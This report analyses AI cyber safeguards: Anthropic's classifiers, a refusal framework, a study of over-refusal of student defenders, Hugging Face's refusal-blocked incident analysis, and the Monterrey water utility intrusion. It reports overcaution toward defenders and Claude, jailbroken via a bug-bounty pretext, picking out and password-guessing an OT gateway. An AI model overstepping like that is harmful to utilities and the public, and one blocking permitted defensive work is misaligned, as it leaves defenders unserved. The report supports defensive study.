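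Because the same model gives the answer and then judges it, a jailbreak that gets Claude to help might also get it to assess the exchange leniently. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss people who try to evade it. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If so, its errors overlap only partly with those of the other methods.

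### Cyber classifiers that name infrastructure

Anthropic now also runs classifiers for cyber misuse, and two of their categories explicitly mention infrastructure. The company releases its most capable model both as Claude Fable, which is available to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to general release in 2026, it published the four categories that its cyber classifiers try to distinguish.

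| Category | Examples relevant to infrastructure | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Manipulating power, water, oil and gas, transport or medical devices by digital means; denial of service; attacks on the internet backbone | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Security assessments of industrial control systems, core telecommunications networks, or payment and interbank systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
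| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Patching, firewall configuration, log analysis, disaster planning | Allow |

The categories therefore name utilities, telecoms and banks. They are more specific than Anthropic's usage policy, which names power grids and water treatment but not the industrial controllers inside them. They cover only digital means, so a different safeguard would have to catch a plan to damage a substation with explosives. They also exclude ordinary financial fraud.

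The engineer's question about a water utility's office network and pump controllers could count as benign or as high-risk dual use. A textbook answer would be benign, because Anthropic includes widely known security practices in that category. Help with assessing a particular utility would be high-risk dual use, even if the utility had asked for the assessment.

Anthropic handles such borderline cases with a safety margin. It sets the classifier to block some requests that look harmless or nearly so, which makes a dangerous one less likely to get through. In the invented example, this raises detection but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for earlier models. The re-released version also had a new classifier, which Anthropic said would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

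In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) estimated that the safeguards for cyber, biology and frontier model work fired on about 5% of ordinary queries. That is a hundred times the refusal rate of the 2026 weapons classifiers, but it is one heavy user's rough estimate and covers more subjects. He still thought the tradeoff reasonable, because the realistic alternative was to use the weaker Claude Opus for everything.

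When Fable blocks a cyber request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. CyberScoop pointed out that users would therefore still have impressive dual-use capabilities, though not unique ones. Opus has its own safeguards, which block prohibited and high-risk uses, according to an earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. A fallback answer is a smaller loss to engineers than a refusal, but it denies attackers only the extra ability that Fable would have provided.

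Anthropic has loosened the safeguards somewhat in later releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, says the classifiers should block the same risky exchanges as on Fable 5 but allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Even so, the company reported fewer false alarms than on Fable 5 at launch, though more than on Opus 5.

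Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% in early testing compared with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, most of the eliminated blocks were false alarms, but the percentage alone cannot show this, since a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

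The margin can affect vetted users too. Anthropic warns members of its Cyber Verification Program that classifiers may block security work their tier allows. How accurately a classifier applies a rule is a separate question from what a developer should refuse and how those refusals hinder defenders.

### Evidence that the cyber classifiers work

No published test of the cyber classifiers gives a detection rate like the nuclear classifier's 94.8%. The evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has no product to sell, so its opinion deserves more weight than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's summary of the tests gives no numbers.

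The September 2026 misuse report seems encouraging because Anthropic found Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in its misuse cases but not Fable or Mythos, except in one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). But Fable 5 came out in June, near the end of the period the report covers. The report also includes only selected cases that Anthropic detected, so it cannot rule out successful but undetected misuse of Fable.

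The system card for Fable 5.1 adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the highest of five levels on the company's draft severity scale. The scale adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. Anthropic can raise the result, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

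The first score depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a common software component that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, although a jailbreak's rating can fall even if the safeguards do not improve. Finding no critical jailbreak also does not rule out jailbreaks at the next level down, which Anthropic calls high.

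### Traffic the classifiers did not cover

A classifier protects only the conversations it runs on, so making it more resistant to jailbreaks does not help where it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap in the company's biological safeguards. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors and used the unprotected access. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the human side of the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

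Privacy agreements can leave a different gap. Under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic does not keep some business customers' conversations, and its older safeguards for these customers screened each request separately. The September 2026 misuse report describes the kind of operation that such screening can miss. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations, and an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

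In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that looks for patterns across requests while the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that, on Anthropic's side, only automated monitors can read the conversations. If the monitors detect a threat, they create a case file without prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. This should help a bank or utility catch a rogue employee, or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. It is less useful against a customer whose own security team is part of the attack, because Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations to check.

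## A rule for refusing cybersecurity requests, and the cost to defenders

Even an accurate classifier gives bad results if the rule behind it is bad. Anthropic's cyber categories show users what the company wants to block, but not how it weighs an attacker's gain against a defender's loss. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., February 2026) proposes an explicit way to weigh the two. All eight researchers worked at Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, when they did the research, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of it.

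### The objection to topic and stated intent

A developer could refuse requests by topic, for instance by blocking anything that matches an attack technique in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Linder and colleagues object that many of these techniques have legitimate uses, and that the catalogue doesn't cover how much harm would follow or how much skill the work takes. In their example, a question about making software start automatically matches the same technique whether it concerns a Windows computer or a Cisco network device. But Windows administrators often need to do this, and antivirus software would probably catch a malicious version. The request is rarer for the Cisco device, where the work takes more expertise and a malicious version is harder to detect.

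Stated intent is no more reliable. The researchers asked three leading models to collect files likely to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the access logs. All three refused under one introduction to the task and complied under another. Attackers have no reason to reveal their intent, so a model that relies on the introduction will mostly stop the careless ones.

### Five scores and a threshold

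Linder and colleagues instead have raters ignore the user's stated purpose and score what the model would actually do.

| Dimension | What raters estimate | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | How likely and severe the harm would be if the user were an attacker | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical |
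| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | Non-expert; apprentice (1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10); expert (10 or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

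The contribution score rises as the model takes over more of the work. Checking a company's code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for vulnerabilities in it contributes a little. Writing an exploit contributes meaningfully, and a model that also finds targets and attacks them does nearly all the work. On the risk scale, harm to critical infrastructure with industry-wide consequences counts as high, and possible loss of life or the collapse of essential services counts as critical.

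The danger of an answer is roughly the increase in an attacker's chance of success multiplied by the harm that success would cause. Contribution and complexity together indicate the size of that increase, because an attacker gains little from help with a step he could easily manage alone. The value to defenders is roughly the benefit of one answer multiplied by the number of legitimate users who need it. Complexity can raise this value too, since an expert-level answer is worth more to an inexperienced defender, so difficulty alone does not justify refusing a request.

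The developer must choose thresholds to turn the scores into a decision. Under the strictest of the paper's three example policies, the model answers only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The model would refuse to review an organisation's domain name settings and suggest security improvements, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests.

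The two looser policies use all five scores in a decision tree, a series of questions that each narrow the outcome. Suppose a request has a meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant benefit. The most permissive policy complies. The middle policy complies if such requests are quite common but refuses if they are quite uncommon. This could work badly for infrastructure, because few people run pump controllers and their routine questions may look rare to a rater from another sector. The researchers call the frequency scores highly subjective and say that developers should probably base them on data.

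The paper does not test how many attackers or defenders these policies would stop. The researchers developed the five dimensions by having experts write and score requests, look for pairs with the same scores that seemed to deserve different answers, and revise the dimensions. This is a sensible way to find what matters, but the scores remain expert opinion, and the experts did not always agree on them. A developer would also still need a system to assign the scores automatically.

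### Three requests about a water utility

The framework gives clear answers at the extremes. The scores below are illustrative and did not come from Irregular.

| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a published standard for securing industrial controllers | None | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common | Answer under all three policies |
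| Review the owner's own network design for weaknesses | Minimal | Medium or high | Practitioner | Significant | Occasional | Depends on the policy and the risk score |
| Get access to a named utility's controllers | Meaningful | High | Expert | Negligible | Quite uncommon | Refuse under all three policies |

The published standard is an easy case. It was written to help utilities, and although an attacker could read it too, it would bring him almost no closer to a working attack.

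The design review is much harder. In the paper's examples, the experts rated a review of cloud permissions as negligible risk and the review of domain name settings as medium. A review of a water utility's network design could plausibly rate higher than either, since a list of the network's weaknesses might help someone interrupt the water supply. The strictest policy would refuse at medium or high risk. The middle policy would probably answer at medium risk, but the paper's examples don't show what it would do at high risk when the benefit is significant.

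Raters who follow the framework give no credit for a user's claim to own the network, because a thief with a copy of the design could say the same. The owner and the thief therefore get the same scores. The framework also doesn't distinguish advice from action. If an engineer asks an AI agent to apply its recommendations to the live network, a mistake could stop the pumps, yet the request might get the same score as a request for written advice. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction.

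The request for access to a named utility's controllers should clearly be refused, but refusal could hinder defenders, since the utility may have hired the user to test those controllers. A rater who recognised that might raise the benefit to moderate, but the risk would still be high. An honest tester would probably need vetted access to get help with this.

Scoring requests one at a time can still miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, so Linder and colleagues call this scoring necessary but not sufficient.

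### Refusals at a student defence competition

The framework includes a score for defensive benefit, but it doesn't measure how often models refuse defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines this using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders in this sanctioned event. The researchers did the study at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and tested three models from 2024.

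The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models most often refused requests for system hardening (configuring a system to make it harder to attack), at 43.8%. They also refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response, but none for log analysis. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, although the paper also counts deflections and answers too generic to act on.

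The researchers detected refusals with software that searched for typical phrases, such as apologies and references to policy. Three of them checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with the software on 80%. The software had flagged half of the sample as refusals, but the three reviewers found only 35%, so the researchers call their refusal rates upper bounds.

That may be too cautious for the overall rate. By these figures, about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals, and about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. If the same error rates applied to the full data, where unflagged responses are far more common, the errors would roughly cancel and the overall rate would stay at about 12%, but the rate for system hardening would fall to about 31%. This correction is rough and based on a small sample, but the problem is serious with or without it.

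### What the models responded to

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing at least one of eleven attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the rest. The two groups contained different requests, although the paper calls them semantically equivalent, and defenders who used attack terms may also have asked for more sensitive help.

The eleven terms also account for surprisingly few of the refusals. Based on the percentages, only about 120 conversations contained any of them, and these produced roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so refusals were of requests that contained none of the terms.

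The paper's better evidence is that a request's meaning predicted refusal more accurately than its attack terms and claims of authorisation did. Campbell and colleagues converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a predictor of refusals on the embeddings. Given one refused request and one answered request, this predictor would pick out the refused one 82.7% of the time. A predictor that had only the attack terms and any claims of authorisation would do so 57.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models therefore seem to have responded to a request's overall resemblance to harmful requests rather than to a list of forbidden words. This is harder to fix than a word list would be, because an explanation of how an intruder keeps access to a computer helps defenders remove him but closely resembles an explanation of how to stay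 there.

Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, a defending team or another sign of authorisation, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed these claims and kept the task, the refusal rate for those requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both attack terms and claims of authorisation, but the percentages imply there were only about ten of these.

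Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The association has some basis, because the GTG-1002 operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate firms.

The study can't show how well the models distinguished defenders from attackers, because it included no attackers. A model that refused 12% of defenders and 90% of attackers would be doing something useful. The models tested are also old. An IEEE Spectrum article, republished by Telkom University, dates the competition data to April 2025. Alex Levinson, a co-author who runs the competition, told the magazine that the researchers had not had a chance to repeat the test, but that he had noticed tighter restrictions at more recent competitions. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,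 a think tank, said that Claude Fable would not read some academic papers for him. He found OpenAI's safeguards less restrictive. These accounts are anecdotal, and Anthropic has since loosened Fable's safeguards, but the accounts suggest that over-refusal did not end with the 2024 models.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The security team at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke in through the company's data-processing systems, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

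Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack so that it could reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as models that had refused much of the work.

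The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers and account monitoring do not apply. Hugging Face says its AI-assisted analysis took hours, when such work usually takes days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

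The models in the competition study had not refused any log analysis, but ordinary logs contain little that resembles an attack, whereas Hugging Face's log contained a lot. Anthropic's published cyber categories for Fable list log analysis as benign, so at least some of the blocks look like mistakes under the company's own rule. The content-based framework would probably also favour answering, because Linder and colleagues cite searching a network log for intrusions as an example of significant defensive benefit. It is less clear whether the framework would favour explaining an unfamiliar exploit in the log in detail.

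It is less clear how the refusals affected Hugging Face's response. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, claims that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no delay. Talos is more convincing when it points out that most organisations, unlike Hugging Face, are not in the business of hosting open-weight models. A water utility, for example, would probably have neither the hardware nor the staff to change models during an attack.

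Talos suggests that organisations measure how often their models refuse them and arrange a fallback in advance. They could rent computing capacity for a model of their choice, or automatically send refused requests to a smaller model they control. Talos also raises the more speculative idea of a model that an industry funds and governs jointly. This might suit small utilities, though many of them could need it at once during a widespread attack.

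The fallback matters more when defences are automated. An engineer can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that after a refusal an AI agent might leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished.

### Whether refusals burden defenders most

The Hugging Face case quickly led to a political argument. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. In its written disclosure, which is milder, the company says the episode is not an argument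 against safety measures on hosted models.

Many critics argue more broadly that refusals hurt defenders while attackers go elsewhere. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that safeguards fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model, because that person can remove its safety training. A commentary from the think tank CEPA adds that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage.

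The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it provides little evidence of how much they obstruct ordinary attackers. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena explain that OpenAI's researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

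Other cases suggest that refusals do hinder attackers somewhat. The CyberAv3ngers group and the GTG-1002 operators used hosted models even though open-weight ones were available, presumably because the hosted models were better or more convenient. Refusals reduce that advantage, by an amount that depends on how far ahead hosted models are. Talos believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap. If so, refusals mainly hurt defenders when an open-weight model would help just as well. They still delay attackers who need help that only the strongest hosted models can give, and defenders can use that time to fix vulnerabilities.

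The opposing argument is that a model cannot verify a stated defensive purpose. A claim to be a defender is useful evidence only if defenders make it more often than attackers do. If models helped more readily when users made the claim, attackers would make it too, and it would soon stop being useful evidence. That is a good reason to ignore the claim, but not to penalise it, as the 2024 models seem to have done, because that penalises honest users who explain themselves.

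The content of a request deserves more weight than its stated purpose. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who make a certain request is an attacker (the figure is invented). Answering everyone is worthwhile only if the total benefit to the other 999 exceeds the harm from helping the attacker. The benefit is clearly greater when the request is for an explanation of a published standard, but it may not be when the request is for access to a named utility's controllers, since one successful attack could leave a town without water. The content of the request affects both the benefit and the harm, while the user's stated purpose barely changes the comparison.

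The two groups of researchers disagree less than their language suggests. Neither would accept a user's word as proof, although Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and Linder and colleagues want decisions to rest on content. Campbell and colleagues propose that the model receive authorisation as a signal from the surrounding system, not as text that anyone can type. Linder and colleagues suggest looser policies for users whose identity the developer has checked. According to The Record, OpenAI did something similar after the attack when it brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme.

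They still differ over unvetted users. Campbell and colleagues want the model to use more of the conversation to infer the user's intent. This could help an engineer whose earlier questions make her job obvious, but a patient attacker can also write a convincing history. For unknown users, it is safer to decide based on the content of the request, provided that the developer also counts the defenders it turns away.

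## The intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey

Attackers used Claude in a campaign against Mexican government bodies that began in December 2025. They got past its first refusals in about 40 minutes. In January 2026 they broke into the office network of the utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey area. Claude found a system there that was linked to the utility's operational technology (OT) and tried to log in by guessing passwords, but none of them worked.

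Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the attackers' files. Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial systems, assessed the part that concerned the utility.

### How the investigators got the material

Gambit found publicly accessible traces of recent attacks while testing new ways to observe hackers online. One set included extensive conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Outsiders rarely get to see such conversations. In the CyberAv3ngers and GTG-1002 cases, the public had to rely on the developer's summary of them.

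Gambit brought in Dragos to evaluate the threat to the utility's industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. An investigator without OT experience could tell that the attackers had been guessing passwords for an internal web page, but might not know what the page gave access to. Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in May 2026. Its blog post, *AI in the Breach*, doesn't mention any records from the utility's own equipment, so the finding that no one breached the OT seems to rest on what the attackers left behind.

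Both firms had a commercial interest in the story. Gambit released its first findings in February, when it also announced that it had raised $61 million, and Dragos sells OT security products. But Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledged the misuse and banned the accounts, so the core of the story doesn't depend on trusting the two firms.

The extent of the damage is less certain. Gambit counts nine compromised organisations including the utility, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts eleven government organisations plus the utility. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, lists 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), the firm's first post on the case,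 puts the number of civil records at 295, presumably a slip. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The state of Jalisco also denied a breach, and the utility did not immediately comment.

### What Claude and GPT each did

SOCRadar dates the preparations to November 2025 and the intrusions to between late December and mid-February. The attackers worked mainly through Claude Code, which GTG-1002 had also used. Their 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude generated about 75% of the commands they ran remotely on victims' systems. This figure covers only those commands, not the whole campaign, and the attackers compromised several of the organisations by manual methods (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

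Claude also wrote many of the tools. The largest was a program of about 17,000 lines, with 49 modules for tasks such as exploring a network after a break-in and collecting credentials. Dragos found that the modules used publicly available techniques and Claude kept revising the program as parts of it failed.

The attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis. One of their programs collected data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and sent it to the model through OpenAI's API. GPT-4.1 turned the data into 2,597 structured reports, which the attackers fed back to Claude, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* uses the same name for this program as Dragos uses for the large program Claude wrote. If the two programs are the same, Claude wrote the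 software that sent the stolen data to GPT-4.1.

All of these figures concern the tax authority. Dragos describes the same division of labour in the intrusion as a whole, but doesn't say in its blog post how much GPT contributed at the utility.

### The system that Claude picked out

The attackers had Claude survey the utility's internal office network but did not ask it to look for OT. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the OT and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. It identified the gateway's function, rated it a valuable target because of its importance to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority.

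Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing. When both rounds failed, the attackers went back to stealing data elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that they gained no view of the utility's industrial operations.

Claude found the gateway unasked, but the attackers were already using Claude to break into networks, and ranking the systems worth attacking is an ordinary part of that job. The finding shows that a general-purpose model has enough knowledge of industrial software to recognise it in passing, not that Claude had its own aim of attacking a water system. This matters because, as Dragos points out, far more attackers work on IT than on OT. Some of them would have overlooked the gateway, but can now use a model to identify it.

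It is harder to know whether these attackers would have passed over the login page without Claude. Dragos says they showed no meaningful knowledge of OT, but they may have known more than they wrote down. A curious intruder could also have looked up the product. Claude saved them the work of looking it up and reading about it, which is real uplift, though probably modest.

In the Monterrey case, Claude got the attackers as far as a login page. Even past the login, they would have needed to understand the utility's pumps and controllers to disrupt the water supply, and the case provides no evidence on whether Claude could have taught them enough. It therefore doesn't support a claim as strong as that of Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised OT knowledge.

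Dragos promotes its report as describing the first documented AI-assisted attack on an operational technology (OT) environment, though the blog post more cautiously calls the case an early real-world observation. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an AI-assisted attack, since users of the CyberAv3ngers accounts had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment and default passwords by 2024.

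### Known methods at higher speed

Dragos found no new OT technique in the material. The models' main contribution was speed. Dragos estimates that Claude cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours, and says the model identified the gateway within hours of getting access to the office network. A tool for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. At the tax authority, Claude edited one attack script eight times in seven minutes.

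The attackers' files can show how long the work took with Claude, but Dragos used its professional judgement to estimate how long it would have taken without it, as no one measured the same attackers working without it. The estimate of "days or weeks" is plausible but too imprecise to calculate uplift.

The lack of novelty is partly reassuring, because defenders already know how to counter these methods. The speed is more worrying for a utility that relies on noticing an intruder before he reaches anything important. Dragos's statement that current models provide no new OT capabilities concerns what the firm had seen attackers do by May 2026. It is little guide to what attackers might do with stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Dragos has used itself.

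### How the safeguards performed

The operation violated both developers' usage policies, so the main question is how well the other safeguards enforced them. Vetting did not apply because the attackers used products available to ordinary customers.

Refusal training worked at first. The attackers said they were taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays people to find flaws in its systems. Claude objected when their instructions included deleting logs, replying, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". This was a good response, based on what the attackers asked for rather than the reason they gave. But they changed their approach, and about 40 minutes after the initial refusal Claude was running code on a live tax authority server.

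Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that Claude resisted certain requests throughout the campaign. It questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to write some tools. Without a count of these refusals, it is hard to say how much they hindered the attackers after the first 40 minutes. Claude still executed 5,317 commands, which suggests that the refusals were only an inconvenience.

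The Dragos blog post mentions no refusal at the utility. Unlike reading a manufacturer's documentation, automated password guessing against a live industrial gateway is not innocent. Claude had also identified the gateway as important to critical infrastructure, and it treated this as a reason to attack when it should have stopped. This is the most worrying detail in the case, because more knowledge of operational technology would not have fixed it.

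It isn't clear whether any classifier flagged the sessions. An Anthropic representative told Claims Journal that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the company's latest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse. The representative was describing protection against future attacks, which doesn't establish what safeguards were running when the attackers used Claude. Under the categories Anthropic later published for Fable 5, its classifiers should block attempts to manipulate a water system.

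Anthropic's account monitoring seems to have been late. The representative said that Anthropic had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. This wording suggests Gambit's tip prompted the investigation, though Anthropic's own systems may have flagged something earlier. The intrusions lasted about seven weeks, whereas Anthropic says it began investigating GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic's statement doesn't include the date of the bans or the number of accounts.

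### OpenAI's two replies

OpenAI responded to the case twice. In February, Gambit said the attackers had asked ChatGPT how to move through networks, which credentials they needed and how likely they were to be detected. OpenAI replied that it had identified attempts to violate its policies, that its tools had refused to comply and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for contacting it.

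In May, OpenAI gave a fuller answer in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. It said the attackers had used other companies' models to carry out the campaign, while also using GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise content from the compromised systems. OpenAI called such large-scale data analysis "inherently dual use", because it can also support legitimate security work and incident response.

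Both replies can be true if OpenAI's models refused the openly harmful questions but carried out the analysis. Even so, the February reply gave the impression that the models had contributed nothing, although 2,597 reports are a substantial contribution.

The point about dual use is fair. If developers refused to summarise data from compromised servers, other incident responders would have the same problem as Hugging Face.

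However, Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, described thousands of reports with instructions for the operator on which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. He appears to have meant the GPT reports, which went well beyond summarising if his description is right. An incident responder needs to know which credentials were exposed to replace them, but doesn't need a plan for using them against the next server. A classifier that checked the reports as well as the incoming data might have distinguished them from incident response work, although authorised penetration testers would ask for similar plans.

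### Similar attacks after the bans

The bans may not have ended the campaign. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed an intrusion from April 2026 and related infrastructure that was still active in June. The targets included municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 discusses this activity together with Gambit's case but does not say outright that the same people were responsible.

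Eventus Security's *Operation Escaneo Targets Mexican Government and Financial Institutions* attributes the later campaign, with medium confidence, to a group called MexicanMafia. Dragos had found no overlap between the Monterrey attackers and any group it was already tracking.

The later attackers ran their own chat interface, which can connect to models from several developers. Unit 42 inferred from this and from repeatedly corrected scripts that the attackers had used AI models to solve technical problems. This is weaker evidence than the conversations Gambit found. If the inference is right, attackers can easily switch to another developer's models when one developer refuses a request or bans an account.

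### What stopped the attack

The immediate obstacle was a password that the attackers couldn't guess. They had also tried to spread through the utility's office network, with little success. SOCRadar attributes this to better patching and maintenance, tighter handling of credentials, and a setting that protects file-sharing traffic from tampering. The attackers took about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids, far less than they took from the tax authority. There is no sign that either developer's safeguards stopped the attempt on the gateway.

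At the utility, ordinary preventive measures contained the damage, though they did not keep the attackers out of the office network. Gambit Security, which argues that companies should put recovery ahead of prevention, wrote that no amount of investment in prevention would have made the campaign impossible. That may be true of the government networks as a whole.

The attackers' priorities probably also helped the utility. Simpson said they wanted as many government identities as possible, and controlling a water utility's pumps would not have helped them get those. Attackers who wanted to cut off the water would probably have made more than two rounds of password guesses, so the utility's success is only weak evidence of how it would fare against a group like CyberAv3ngers. Dragos recommends monitoring inside OT networks in case preventive controls fail. This advice suits its business, but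 it is also sensible when so much depends on one password.

### What each party could see

The attackers split the work between two services. The table shows what each party could probably see, based on how the services work and what the investigators published.

| Party | Probably visible | Probably not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Instructions to Claude; the commands Claude ran and their results; GPT reports that the attackers passed back | The OpenAI accounts; intrusions by hand |
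| OpenAI | Server data sent to GPT-4.1; the resulting reports; questions to ChatGPT | How the attackers obtained the data; Claude's attempt on the gateway |
| Gambit and Dragos | Conversations with Claude; scripts and reports from both halves of the operation | The developers' internal warnings and account details; anything the attackers did not save |

The split hindered OpenAI more than Anthropic, because the tax authority's own security team might have sent the same server data for analysis after a break-in. OpenAI couldn't reasonably ban every customer who sends such data, but it could act if Anthropic reported that data from the same servers had appeared in a hacking session.

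Anthropic had much less need to see OpenAI's half of the activity. Claude was running commands on government networks for people who had asked it to help hide their tracks, and it had told them that this request was suspicious. A human reviewer who read those sessions would have had ample grounds for a ban. So the split between the two companies doesn't explain why Anthropic apparently needed a tip from Gambit.

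Threat-sharing agreements between developers could help in such cases, but only after one developer has noticed something worth sharing. Gambit did not need either developer to notice, because it had files from the attackers' side. Those files let it follow the stolen data from the tax authority's servers to GPT-4.1 and back to Claude. Dragos could then judge how close the attackers had come to the utility's machinery.

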